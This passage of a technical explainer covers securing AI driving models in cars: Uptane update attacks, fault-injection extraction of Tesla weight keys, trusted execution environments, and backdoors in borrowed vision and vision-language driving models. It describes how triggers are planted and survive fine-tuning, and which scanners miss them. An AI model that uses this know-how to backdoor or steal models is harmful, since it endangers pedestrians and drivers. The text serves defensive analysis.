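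Recovering from the theft of the Director's online keys is expensive. The carmaker can use Root to replace the keys over the air on computers with full verification, but *Best Practices* recommends calling the cars in to a dealership, partly to inspect them and partly because computers with partial verification can't replace the keys securely by themselves.

### Searching the rules for attacks

Researchers use formal verification to find weaknesses in the rules of a protocol rather than in a particular car. They write the rules as a mathematical model that includes an attacker, who can usually read, block, replay and alter messages but cannot forge a signature without the key. A program then searches the possible sequences of messages for one that breaks a stated property, such as "no computer accepts an older version".

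*A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) tested eight properties in nine situations, ranging from no attacker to one who controls the car's internal network and holds keys from both repositories. One program, Tamarin, worked out which messages the attacker could forge and which he could only replay. A second, Kind 2, used those results to search for attacks. Some searches ran out of time, so a few combinations of property and situation remain undecided. The paper implies three timeouts in one place and six in another.

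The team found all five known weaknesses and six new ones. The six are apparently the three attacks its list marks as new and the three known attacks it marks as easier than earlier work had assumed. Two of the new attacks replay old version reports or manifests, so that the Director chooses updates for software the car no longer runs. The third is a rollback that becomes possible if the carmaker leaves out the optional release counters and the optional metadata version numbers that rise with every change. It might do so because it regards two files as interchangeable.

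The freeze attack is the most troubling known attack. Lorch and colleagues found that it requires no stolen keys, although earlier work had assumed that the attacker needed keys from both repositories. Expiry dates only help a car that knows the date, and *Best Practices* gives contradictory instructions for a car that receives no valid time message. It tells the main ECU in one passage to continue with its old time, and in another it tells every ECU to abandon the update. If the car continues, its clock does not advance and old metadata never appears to expire.

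Kirk and colleagues had already tested Uptane's reference software on test hardware in 2023, using attack sequences derived from a formal model, according to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025). The defences worked against the attacks in the model, but freeze and spoofing attacks became feasible when an implementation left out defences such as expiry checks. Lorch and colleagues object that this work considered only attackers outside the vehicle. Both studies show that preventing freeze attacks depends on a working expiry check, because the attack succeeds if the check is missing (Kirk) or relies on a stopped clock (Lorch).

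The body that maintains Uptane accepted Lorch's findings. According to the paper, version 2.1 of the standard dealt with both replay attacks, but the freeze problem was still under discussion when the paper appeared. *Best Practices* 2.1.0 still contains both conflicting instructions. A carmaker can avoid the freeze problem by making the car abandon an update when it cannot confirm the time. An attacker who blocks the time messages will then block updates as well, but the car can report the failure once it is back in contact.

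These attacks concern computers with partial verification, so they do not show that a perception computer with full verification has the same weaknesses. Lorch and colleagues' model contained one main ECU and two others, and left out delegation to suppliers. They also knew of no complete, freely available implementation to test the attacks on. They report that the version in Automotive Grade Linux, an open operating system for cars, omits parts of the metadata verification. A real car may therefore be less secure than one that fully follows the standard.

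### What the UniSUF proofs cover

UniSUF is a different update design. Hagen and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars set out to prove that it meets its own requirements. For each update, UniSUF creates a signed package for one vehicle, with a deadline. The package contains encrypted instructions and keys, while the software is stored in a separate repository. The supplier signs the software, then the update system encrypts it and signs it again, so the car can reject an altered file before decrypting it.

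The team used ProVerif, another program for checking security protocols, to prove that the attacker in the model cannot learn the secret keys or software, that the car accepts only unaltered material from the proper source, and that nobody can reuse material from an earlier update. According to the paper, replay protection and checks that certain values only rise keep the steps in the correct order. The team did not prove liveness, meaning that every update eventually succeeds or fails instead of hanging forever. The abstract lists liveness among the verified properties, but the discussion of related work says the team only argued for it from the design.

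One of the secrecy goals is also only partly proved, because ProVerif can show that an attacker never learns a key but not that only the authorised programs in the car can access it.

The proofs generously assume that all but one of the communication links are secure and that an attacker can delay a message only for a limited time. The liveness proof therefore does not cover an attacker who blocks the network indefinitely. The model also has only one supplier and one ECU per car, so it cannot show whether two ECUs might end up with incompatible versions. The longer list of attacks on Uptane is not evidence that UniSUF is safer, because Lorch and colleagues gave their attacker stolen keys, whereas the UniSUF threat model describes an attacker on the network.

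### When the update is a ten-gigabyte model

Most of these rules date from a time when updates were much smaller than a large driving model. *ScalOTA* (Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo, 2023) estimates that an update of more than 1 GB can take a week over a 4G mobile network, since a typical car is in use for about an hour a day. That is about 0.3 megabits per second for seven hours, which is slow for 4G and is best taken as a bad case. A 10 GB model would take ten weeks at that speed, but only 2 hours and 13 minutes, or three days of ordinary driving, at 10 megabits per second. The paper also cites experiments in which fewer than 20 cars updating at once reached the limit of a mobile cell.

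Shoker and colleagues propose storing updates at charging stations, where cars could download them by cable. In their tests on a computer cluster, this cut download time and mobile data use by up to a factor of ten. The stations would not need signing keys, because the car still verifies the carmaker's metadata. But they would hold copies of the update files, and the design leaves it to the carmaker to encrypt them.

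The Director's metadata may expire after a day, before a download that takes several days has finished. The car then has to fetch new metadata before it installs anything. It can keep the part it has already downloaded if the new metadata lists the same hash, but it may have to start again if a newer version has come out. A carmaker that releases a model every week could therefore keep cars with poor reception permanently on old versions, which is also the effect of a freeze attack. Uptane requires computers to watch for suspiciously slow downloads, but with a file this large, a weak signal could look much the same as deliberate interference.

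Uptane's basic metadata gives a hash for the whole file, so the car may not detect damage in the first megabyte until it has downloaded the last. The standard lets carmakers add their own fields, and one could hold the root of a hash tree so that the car would download only the damaged blocks again.

Uptane also supports delta updates, which contain only the differences from the installed file. If a supplier retrained 2 of a model's 40 equally large layers, the delta for a 10 GB model would be about 0.5 GB. Retraining every layer changes almost every weight slightly, so the delta may be nearly as large as the model. The Director can compute deltas on request, or the carmaker can prepare them in advance and store them in the Image repository. Storing them there protects them better if someone breaks into the Director, but the carmaker would need a separate delta for each old version still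 on the road. In either case, the car should hash the rebuilt model and compare it with the full file's signed hash.

Storage is another constraint, since keeping version 11 until version 12 has passed its checks takes 20 GB for a 10 GB model. If there is no room, Uptane recommends copying the working file elsewhere, perhaps to the main ECU, before overwriting it. Over a 100-megabit-per-second internal network, that copy would take more than 13 minutes, and restoring it would take just as long. The car may also reject its own backup if it raises the anti-rollback counter before version 12 has started successfully.

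Finally, the model has to match the code that uses it. Suppose version 12 of the model reports electric scooters as a separate class, which version 6 of the braking software does not recognise. The Director's inventory should prevent it from choosing that pair, but each computer installs its update separately, so one update can succeed while the other fails. Lorch and colleagues found that an attacker on the car's internal network could cause this mismatch without stealing any keys. Ordinary failures, such as a flat battery during the update, could also cause it.

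If the model and its code run on the same computer, the carmaker can put both in one signed file, which Uptane allows, though this makes the download larger. If they run on different computers, it is safer for each computer to keep its old version until both have verified their new ones, and then for both to switch together. The computers can also compare versions each time the car starts and return to the old pair if the new versions do not match.

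## Can encryption keep a model secret inside a car someone else owns?

The perception computer in our Norwegian car now holds a genuine copy of version 12 of the pedestrian detector, and the customer owns that computer. He can take it out of the car, connect his own equipment and try to copy the weights. To stop him, the carmaker has to protect the weights in transit, in storage and while a chip computes with them. Encryption works well in transit and in storage, as long as nobody gets the key. Protecting the weights during computation is harder, because the chip needs the real weight of 1.5, not an encrypted version of it. Some methods can calculate directly with encrypted numbers, but Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) note in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* that the heavy computation and communication they require limits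 their use.

### One key for the model, another for the car

In the earlier example of simple encryption, an attacker could change the encrypted number 196 to 296 without knowing the key. Authenticated encryption exposes such a change with a tag, a short code that depends on a secret and on every part of the encrypted data. Suppose the sender and the car also share the secret numbers 3, 5 and 2, plus a fourth, 8, that they use only for this message. The sender multiplies the three digits of 196 by 3, 5 and 2 respectively, then adds the results and 8 to get the tag, 3 + 45 + 12 + 8 = 68. If someone changes 196 to 296, the car calculates 71 instead and discards the message. The attacker can't correct the tag because he doesn't know that the first digit is multiplied by 3.

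AES-256-GCM, a widely used encryption scheme, works similarly. Its tags are usually 128 bits long, which makes them practically impossible to guess. A tag can also reveal changes to information that is left unencrypted, such as the model's version and the vehicle type. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes data-centre hardware that uses this scheme to protect data sent between the main processor and a GPU.

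Each message encrypted with the same key needs a different one-time number. If a carmaker encrypted versions 11 and 12 with the same key and one-time number, someone could compare the two files to learn how the weights differ, and could work out how to forge tags. Using a new key for each version avoids this. If a 10 GB file has a single tag, the car should not use any of the weights until it has processed the whole file. Designers can avoid this wait by splitting the file into numbered blocks, each with its own tag.

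Encrypting the detector separately for each of 500,000 cars would produce 5 million GB of data, because each copy of the model is 10 GB. The two-key method described earlier, which engineers call key wrapping, needs far less storage because the carmaker encrypts the model once and only its key separately for each car. A wrapped key takes about 100 bytes, so the keys for the whole fleet take roughly 50 MB.

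A thief still needs only one car, because every wrapping contains the same model key. Encrypting the model separately for each car would not help much either, since every copy decrypts to the same weights.

### How Tesla's Hardware 4 handles its weights

Kühnapfel and colleagues, the team from TU Berlin, describe how Tesla applies key wrapping in its fourth-generation Autopilot computer, Hardware 4. Its main chip contains ordinary processor cores, a neural-network processor, a security processor that controls the start-up and the keys, and a safety processor that also handles the key to the weights. The process works as follows:

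1. The ordinary processor downloads the encrypted weights from Tesla's server and asks for their key.
2. The server wraps the key for this car, adds an authentication code and signs the message.
3. The safety processor verifies the signature with a Tesla public key stored in its firmware, then unwraps the key.
4. It encrypts the key again, this time with a key that belongs to the chip, and saves the result in flash storage.
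5. When the car needs the model, the chip loads the encrypted weights into the neural processor's secure memory, recovers their key and decrypts them there.

To wrap the weight key, the server and the car have to agree on a secret over an open connection. The server first creates a temporary key pair. As an example with small numbers, suppose both sides publicly use 5 and 23, the car's private key is 7 and the server's temporary private key is 3. The car raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 17. The server does the same with 3 and sends 10. The car then raises 10 to the 7th power, the server raises 17 to the 3rd, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 14, which is the shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but not 14. Tesla's version uses elliptic curves and much larger numbers, and turns the shared secret into the key that wraps the weight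 key.

This design protects the model in transit with the wrapped key, in storage with the chip's own key, and during computation with the secure memory. A separate circuit encrypts everything on the computer's storage drive, including data unrelated to the model.

Kühnapfel and colleagues defeated the chip's start-up checks with a power-supply attack, a form of fault injection. It succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts on one chip, or about once in 206. Their equipment made 33 attempts a second, so a success took about 6 seconds on average and the whole test about half an hour. A failure rate above 99.5% gives little protection when an attacker can retry this quickly. Other chips may be easier or harder to disturb, but the team used mostly the same attack on the previous generation, Hardware 3, and found no new countermeasures in Hardware 4.

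The researchers list the key that identifies the board to Tesla's servers as extractable, along with the weight key. They also list the storage drive's key, but with a question mark. The chip's own encryption keys, like its root key, seemed safe. The slides are evidence that a thief could get the weight key, but they do not show a decrypted model or establish that anyone has stolen the weights.

The difference comes from where the chip holds each key. Its cryptographic circuit loads the chip's own keys directly into key slots, which the circuit can use but software cannot read. The unwrapped weight key, however, passes through the safety processor's memory, where software can read it. Kühnapfel and colleagues therefore recommend key slots wherever possible. A slot would stop a thief from copying the weight key, but a thief who controls the processor might still use the circuit to decrypt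 the weights. To prevent that, the hardware would also have to restrict where the decrypted weights can go.

### What Tesla and other makers have done about it

In December 2023, the team presented its attack on an earlier Autopilot computer. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress*, a reprint of a report from *Stern* magazine, the researchers used a board from a scrapped car and tools worth about 600 euros, and shared their findings with Tesla. Halfacree (2024), in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*, reported that Tesla had not publicly responded. Tesla does not appear to have responded publicly to the Hardware 4 findings either. On its *Product Security* page, the company promises to investigate legitimate reports and to try to correct any vulnerability quickly. A quick fix may be difficult here, because an over-the-air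 update cannot replace the chip or its power circuits.

Hardware 4 came out in 2023, so its lack of new countermeasures doesn't show that Tesla ignored the December talk. But carmakers already had reason to expect such attacks. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used fault injection to defeat the entire boot security of an NVIDIA chip found in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system, and extracted decryption keys that the chip uses later in start-up. In a Calendify announcement for a December 2025 talk, the speaker describes a flaw in the same chip's built-in boot code and says the exploit also works on Tesla's Autopilot hardware. If that code is read-only, as such code normally is, Tesla can't remove the flaw with an update.

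Better protection is possible, at least on small chips. TROOPERS's *Happy Little Accidents* (2025) describes tests of a Mercedes-Benz immobilizer, the device that stops a car from starting without its key. The immobilizer's chip monitors the supply voltage and the clock signal, and the researchers achieved only partial breakthroughs. An immobilizer is far simpler than a driving computer, so these tests do not show how well the same measures would work in one, or what they would cost.

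### Keeping the operating system away from the weights

Most thieves would find the car's software easier to attack than its power supply. Wang, Shi and colleagues explain in *TZ-LLM* (2025) that even when an app's developer encrypts the model file, the weights end up unencrypted in memory, where someone who controls the operating system can read them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read.

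A TEE can also prove what software it is running, which is called attestation. The hardware signs a report of what it has loaded, and a server can check the report before releasing a secret. In the method Abdollahi and colleagues describe, the device creates a protected area that connects to the model owner's server and sends the signed report. The owner sends the model only after checking that the area contains the approved software. A carmaker could release the key to its weights in the same way, so that a car with altered software would not receive the key.

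Data centres already extend this protection to GPUs, which do most of a model's computation. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's server hardware protects the weights on the main processor, in GPU memory and on the links between chips. A car's computer has less memory and power than a server, so evidence from phones and small boards is a better guide to what a carmaker could expect.

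Wang and colleagues used TrustZone, an established technology that divides an Arm processor into an ordinary side and a secure side. They ran language models on a small Arm board with a neural processor. Without the neural processor, a model with 8 billion weights took 164 seconds just to read a 512-token prompt, so the secure side needed access to it. Installing a complete driver on each side would have added about 60,000 lines of code to the secure side, and each switch between the sides would have taken 32 milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so a single switch would use nearly all the time between pictures. The team instead left scheduling and power management to the ordinary side and put only the part that launches the secure jobs, about 1,000 lines, on the secure side.

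Loading the model securely from scratch also added as much as 11.6 seconds, partly because the system had to clear a large continuous area of memory. Decrypting the 8 GB of weights took only 0.9 seconds. Wang and colleagues hid much of the delay by preparing the next layers while the chip was computing the current ones. The first word of an answer then took on average 5.2% to 28.3% longer than with a similarly optimised model outside the secure side, depending on the model and task. Later words came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. A driving model that stays in memory for the whole journey would probably be closer to the lower figures, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

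Abdollahi and colleagues studied a newer Arm design, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which lets a device create protected virtual machines and adjust their memory more flexibly. They ran eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to a chat assistant of about 1.2 GB, 25 times each in a protected machine and 25 times each in an ordinary one. The protected machine needed 17% to 22% more processor instructions in total. The percentage increase was much larger for passing data in and out, sometimes 100% or more, but this was a small part of the work.

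Suppose our detector normally needs 25 milliseconds per picture. A 22% increase would bring that to 30.5 milliseconds, and the detector would still finish before the next picture arrives. A detector that normally needs 28 milliseconds would finish too late. This is only a rough guide, because no CCA hardware existed when the team ran its tests. The simulator counted instructions correctly but could not measure time reliably, and the models ran without a GPU or neural processor.

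To save time, some designers keep only the most sensitive layers in the protected area and run the rest outside. Abdollahi et al. and Wang et al. both advise against this, citing Zhang et al., who found that an attacker can combine the exposed weights with a public pre-trained model to steal private information. A carmaker that starts from a public base such as Alpamayo should take this seriously, because an attacker can download the same base.

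Cars also run several models, possibly from different suppliers. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, includes work on devices that run more than one protected model. A malicious model could leak the input data or help to steal another model on the same device. A supplier may therefore want its detector isolated from other suppliers' models as well as from the operating system.

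TEEs can protect a model from malicious software, but their protection is less convincing against the car's owner. The TrustZone and CCA studies both exclude physical attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so someone who can connect equipment to the memory chips may be able to read the weights. Wang and colleagues' design also relies on secure boot to verify that the trusted software is genuine, and Kühnapfel and colleagues defeated secure boot on the Tesla board.

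### Scrambling the file instead of encrypting it

In *AI-MTD* (2025), Gilkarov and Dubin propose obfuscation as a faster alternative to encryption. Their method rearranges the model's weights. The receiver downloads the scrambled model, then logs in to a server to get the mapping, which is used to restore the weights to their original order. People without the mapping can still open the file and see the model's type and size, which is useful for a public model-sharing site.

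For models of 2,400 to 2,500 MB, scrambling took 0.11 seconds and encryption took 17.9. Restoring the model took 0.13 seconds with scrambling and 19.2 with encryption. But the slow times reflect the chosen encryption method more than encryption in general. Gilkarov and Dubin used Fernet, a convenient format for programmers that also converts the encrypted data into text characters, on a server with a 20-core processor. Wang and colleagues decrypted 8 GB in 0.9 seconds on a small Arm board. At that rate, a 2,500 MB model would take about 0.3 seconds. The two tests used different software and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that scrambling would save a carmaker a fraction of a second, not 19 seconds. The scrambling method also added about 4 seconds when saving a model of that size.

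The security claim is even weaker. The mapping serves as a key, so the carmaker has to deliver it and hide it from the owner, as with an encryption key. Unlike encryption, rearranging also leaves every weight visible. In our toy detector, a thief who sees the values 1.5 and −2 needs to try only two orders. A real model has far too many orders to try, but a fine-tuned model often resembles its public base, which a thief might use to work out where each weight belongs. Wang and colleagues warn that attacks based on public models can defeat related schemes that scramble the parts of a model outside a TEE.

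Gilkarov and Dubin report that their system detected all 129 models they had tampered with. It compared hashes, a check that could also be used with any encrypted model. They did not test whether an attacker could restore the scrambled weights without the mapping. They also assume that once the user's device is compromised, it is too late for a defense to help, and they suggest encryption as an optional extra layer. In a car, encryption has to be the main protection, because the owner may be the one stealing the model.

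### What a thief can do with the weights

Wang and colleagues note that a large model may cost millions of dollars to develop, so a copy is valuable to a competitor. He could run our detector on a salvaged board and use its outputs to train his own model. He could not install it directly in his own cars, because the compiled file fits one type of chip and the model needs cameras in certain positions. Aussiedlerbote says competitors will very likely use the Berlin team's method to get at company secrets, but it does not name one that has.

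A copy also helps someone who wants to fool the model. Someone with only the car has black-box access, which means he can show it scenes and observe how it reacts. With the weights, he has white-box access and can calculate which change will have the most effect. The toy detector gave the pedestrian a score of 0.95, with a threshold of 0.5. The thief can see from its weights that the "wheels" score counts for more than the "upright shape" score. Raising "wheels" by 0.23 is enough to hide the pedestrian, whereas "upright shape" would have to fall by 0.3. He can make such calculations at home as often as he likes, and the result may work against every car with the same weights, even though the files in those cars are unaltered.

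Tencent's Keen Security Lab made a real Tesla on Autopilot enter the wrong lane by making minor changes to the road, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. The researchers could also control the steering remotely, so they were not ordinary outsiders, and their result does not show how much harder the attack would be for someone without inside knowledge.

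Abdollahi and colleagues measured how much white-box access helps with another attack, finding out whether a particular picture was in the training data. This matters if the pictures come from customers' cars. They attacked two image classifiers using three sets of pictures and varied how much similar data the attacker had. Hiding the weights reduced the attacker's success rate by 8.3 percentage points on average, but the effect varied. The rate fell from 84% to 76% in one test and from 83.9% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, in another. In a few cases the attacker did slightly or clearly better without the weights. Most attacks without the weights still did better than guessing.

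### What secrecy hides from investigators

Security that keeps competitors out of a car's computer also keeps out people with better reasons to examine it. In the Chaos Computer Club's announcement of the 2023 talk, the Berlin researchers explain that the Autopilot computer's security protects Tesla's code and models but also keeps third parties from camera recordings and sensor data that could help in crash investigations. Kühnapfel and colleagues list other uses for outside access, including checks for privacy violations and security flaws, and warn that the opportunity for independent analysis is shrinking.

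The team's own work supports this argument. On the scrapped car's board, they found a deleted video from the car and a hidden "Executive Mode" that, according to Aussiedlerbote, lets the car drive without manual intervention. A safety authority would want to know about such a mode, and outsiders could confirm it only by breaking in.

However, the previous owner may not have wanted strangers to find that video. Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data* reports that in 2020 a researcher known as greentheonly found sensitive customer data in used Tesla parts for sale on eBay. Encrypted storage protects drivers from this, so simply removing it would be a poor way to help investigators.

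Treating the recordings and the weights separately would be better. An investigator who wants to know why our car hit a pedestrian in a dark coat needs the camera pictures, the detector's output and the version of the model. Tesla uses different keys for the storage drive and the weights, and a carmaker with a similar design could release the recordings without giving away the model. It could also let an independent laboratory test the same version on the crash pictures inside a TEE, with attestation to prove which version is running.

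Such a test could show that the detector misses people in dark coats, but the laboratory might need the weights to find out why or to search for a planted backdoor. The carmaker could provide them under a confidentiality agreement. Either way, the investigator would depend on help from a company that may be liable for the crash, unless the law obliges it to cooperate.

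## What hidden faults survive when a borrowed model is adapted?

Suppose nobody has tampered with our Norwegian car. Its pedestrian detector arrived with a valid signature, and the weights have stayed secret. The detector can still be dangerous if the base model its developers downloaded already contained a backdoor. The signature shows who approved the weights, but it can't reveal the backdoor because nobody has to run the model to sign it or to check the signature. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out in *BadNets*, an early study of such attacks, that someone who uploads a backdoored model to a sharing site can publish a correct hash with it.

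Developers rarely use a base model unchanged, so a fault must also survive their own training to affect the adapted model. Whether it survives depends on where it is in the model and which weights the developers change.

### Retraining the last layers or the whole network

Transfer learning means reusing a trained model for a related task. In a vision network, the early layers pick out edges and patches of colour, later layers combine these into shapes, and the last few turn the shapes into an answer. Edges look much the same in every country, so developers can freeze the early layers and retrain only the last few, which can take just a few hours on one GPU. They can also retrain the whole network, starting from the borrowed weights, but this usually needs more data and computing time.

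The toy detector shows why the first method can preserve a fault. It scored a person 0.9 for "upright shape" and 0.2 for "wheels". Suppose the borrowed layers also produce a third score, which is 0 in ordinary pictures and 1 when a particular sticker is in view. The developers replace the last layer, set its weights randomly and train it on clean pictures. In the simplest training method, each picture changes a weight by a small step size times the error times the score that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.1 and an error of 0.5, the weight for "upright shape" changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045. The sticker's weight never changes, because its score is 0 in every clean picture. If that weight started at −1, it is still −1 when the car goes on sale. A pedestrian who normally scores 0.95 then scores −0.05 whenever the sticker is in view, so the detector misses him.

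Retraining the whole network also changes the layers that recognise the sticker. Training on clean pictures does not directly penalise that ability, but the changes to the weights may weaken it. A backdoor can therefore fade slowly, and the developers cannot tell how much of it is left unless they know the trigger.

### Traffic signs in 2017 and 2022

Gu and colleagues trained a sign detector on 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs and gave it a backdoor triggered by a sticker the size of a Post-it note. One version classified 89.3% of clean signs correctly, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, so ordinary tests would not have exposed it. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs.

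The team then adapted a backdoored US model to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. They kept the early layers and retrained the last three from scratch on clean pictures.

| Swedish model adapted from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The sticker lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in the model without a backdoor, perhaps because it covered part of the sign, and by 13.3 points in the backdoored model, so the fault had survived in a weaker form. A customer who compared the two models on clean signs would have preferred the backdoored one. In a strengthened version of the attack, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, the source of the paper's often-quoted drop of 25%. That version was also less accurate on clean signs, at 68.3%, so a careful customer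 might have rejected it.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared how well three kinds of backdoor in a model for German road signs survived fine-tuning on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. The first kind, which an attacker makes by editing the weights of a finished model, disappeared after one pass through the Belgian images. The second, which Gu and colleagues had used and which a model learns from poisoned data, faded slowly. The third, which is built into the network's structure, remained throughout.

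A structural backdoor is hidden in a model's architecture, the description of how its layers connect, which developers often copy from public code. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, so the backdoor can survive retraining. Bober-Irizar and colleagues discarded all the weights of one such model and retrained it from scratch to recognise celebrities. The retrained model worked only modestly worse than normal without the trigger, but identified every face as Will Smith when the trigger was present.

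With this kind of backdoor, the attacker could make the network give a wrong answer but could not choose which one, and anyone who inspects the design can see the extra wiring. Many harmless networks contain shortcuts between layers, but a lasting structural backdoor needs a path from the raw picture towards the output that avoids every trainable weight. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any design with such a path, but warn that it would be harder to spot in networks designed by automatic search, which are already irregular. A carmaker could avoid much of the problem by building the network from its own reviewed code and loading only the borrowed weights into it.

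### Backdoors in models that drive

Recent tests have moved from sign detectors to vision-language models, which take pictures and a question as input and reply in words. Some experimental driving systems use them to describe a scene or choose a manoeuvre. In such a model, a vision encoder usually turns the pictures into numbers, and a connector passes these to a language model.

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) backdoored two general-purpose models so that they recommended sudden braking or acceleration when an everyday object was in view. In 100 real photographs of people holding red balloons, one model recommended accelerating 92% of the time. The researchers then trained a backdoored model further on between 600 and 3,000 clean driving samples. The attack generally became less successful as the number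 of samples rose, and its success rate fell to as low as 0% with 3,000.

Ni and colleagues consider this defence impractical for companies that rely on outside models, because it takes almost as much work as fine-tuning a clean model. That objection is weak for our carmaker, which has to fine-tune the model anyway. More seriously, they tested the defence against only one trigger object, a football, which was already among the less effective triggers. The backdoor may also have been easy to remove, because the usual training method for this model freezes the vision encoder and changes only the connector and language model. The clean training could therefore overwrite the same weights that held the backdoor.

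A backdoor can also sit in the part of the model that stays frozen during adaptation. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes how a backdoor in a shared vision encoder passes to the models that others build on it. In its driving example, a backdoored model advises the car to keep its speed and continue, but this is a single illustration, not a driving test.

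Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) provide stronger evidence in *BadDreamer*. They studied a system in which a "world model" predicts the next frames of the camera video and a separate action module uses that prediction to choose a path. They put a backdoor in the world model by poisoning 5% of its fine-tuning clips, then froze that model and trained the action module only on clean driving. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet, whom the backdoored world model tended to leave out of its predictions. The system carried on when it should have slowed or stopped in 90.3% of the triggered cases, compared with 17.5% for a system without the backdoor. On clean scenes, the backdoored system's path errors were no larger than normal. The test used recorded video, so the planned path never changed what happened next, and the team tried no defence.

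Two other teams planted backdoors by training small sets of added weights. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made models begin their answers with a long irrelevant text when a faint reflection appeared in the picture. The answer could still be correct, but it came late. In one case the average answer grew from about 177 words to 229. At 50 words a second, the extra words take about a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. The delay is dangerous only if the car waits for the whole answer, and a carmaker could limit the answer's length.

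Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, triggered a backdoor by combining graffiti in the picture with a question in an unexpected language. Their high success rates need some caution because every one is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the team may have used as few as 20 triggered test cases. The graffiti alone worked in only 11.67% of cases on the larger model, so an attacker who could paint a wall but not change the question would usually fail.

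| Models and year of the test | Driving data | Attack success | Effect of later clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, 2024 | nuScenes, a public set of driving scenes | 57.1% to 89.5% | As low as 0 after 3,000 samples, for LLaVA-1.5 and one trigger |
| Qwen2-VL (2 billion weights) and LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion), 2025 | DriveLM, questions and answers about driving scenes | 0 to 45.8% with 10% of the data poisoned; up to 70.9% with 20% | No test |
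| DriveVLM-Base and DriveVLM-Large, 2026 | DriveLM with nuScenes pictures | Averages of 86.67% and 90.00% | No test |
| VaViM world model with VaVAM action module, 2026 | nuScenes video | 90.3% | The figure already includes clean training of the action module; no test of retraining the world model |

Evidence from robots suggests that an attacker can also design a fault to survive later fine-tuning. The attack in *BadVLA* (2025) keeps the fault in a perception part that stays frozen while the rest of the model trains on clean data. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) instead places it in parts of a base model that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes. After users had fine-tuned the model on clean data, that attack still succeeded in 95.3% of cases in one set of simulations, 91.7% in another and 79.8% on real robot tasks, compared with 31.7%, 39.4% and 36.6% for BadVLA. These models control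 robots, not cars, but they are vision-language-action models, like NVIDIA's Alpamayo.

### What the available checks can find

The carmaker can start by choosing suppliers carefully and recording where the weights and data came from. The number of backdoors this prevents is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many suppliers would otherwise have planted one. If a base model is found to have a backdoor, linked signatures show which cars contain a model derived from it. But somebody has to check the records. On a popular sharing site in 2017, Gu and colleagues found a model whose published hash did not match the download, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch.

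Poisoned training data is hard to find by inspection because an attacker may need very little of it. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on image classifiers that succeeds at least 90% of the time with no more than 0.01% of the training data poisoned, or 100 pictures in a million. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 of those million pictures at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and may not recognise it, since some attacks leave the correct label in place.

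Some backdoor scanners examine each input while the model is running, for example by altering the picture slightly and checking whether the answer is suspiciously stable. Others examine the model itself. One well-known method takes each possible answer and searches for the smallest change to a picture that forces the model to give it. If one answer needs a far smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor. This method suits a sign classifier with ten possible answers better than a driving model that writes sentences or plans a path.

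Feng and colleagues list ten attacks and rate five as resistant to detection from inputs and three as resistant to methods that repair the model. However, they are promoting their own attack, which they rate as resistant to both, and their ratings concern ordinary image classifiers. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) studies driving agents whose trigger is a pattern of movement by other vehicles. Most existing scanners expect a fixed pattern, so they could not be applied directly. Two defences used during training were insufficient, according to the paper, although one of them, smoothing the recorded movements, helped somewhat, mainly when the attack caused sudden braking.

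Pruning can remove a backdoor that has its own neurons, the small units that make up each layer. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their US model that were active only when the trigger was present. They suggested inspecting parts of a network that stay inactive during testing, but did not test this as a defence. Deleting a neuron that is inactive on 10,000 clean pictures will not change the model's answers to those pictures, but the model may need that neuron to recognise something they don't show, such as a moose. Pruning weights also cannot repair a structural backdoor.

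Fine-tuning on trusted data has produced the widest range of results, from almost complete removal in Ni and colleagues' test to almost none in the robot simulations. Ni and colleagues probably left the vision encoder frozen, so their result does not show what retraining the whole network would achieve. A carmaker could test whether its normal adaptation process removes backdoors by first planting a known, harmless one in a copy of the base model. If the planted backdoor survives, a real one might too. Its removal would provide evidence only about that type of backdoor, not about one designed to last. Retraining from scratch removes any fault stored in the weights, as Bober-Irizar and colleagues confirmed, but it also loses everything the carmaker wanted from the base model.

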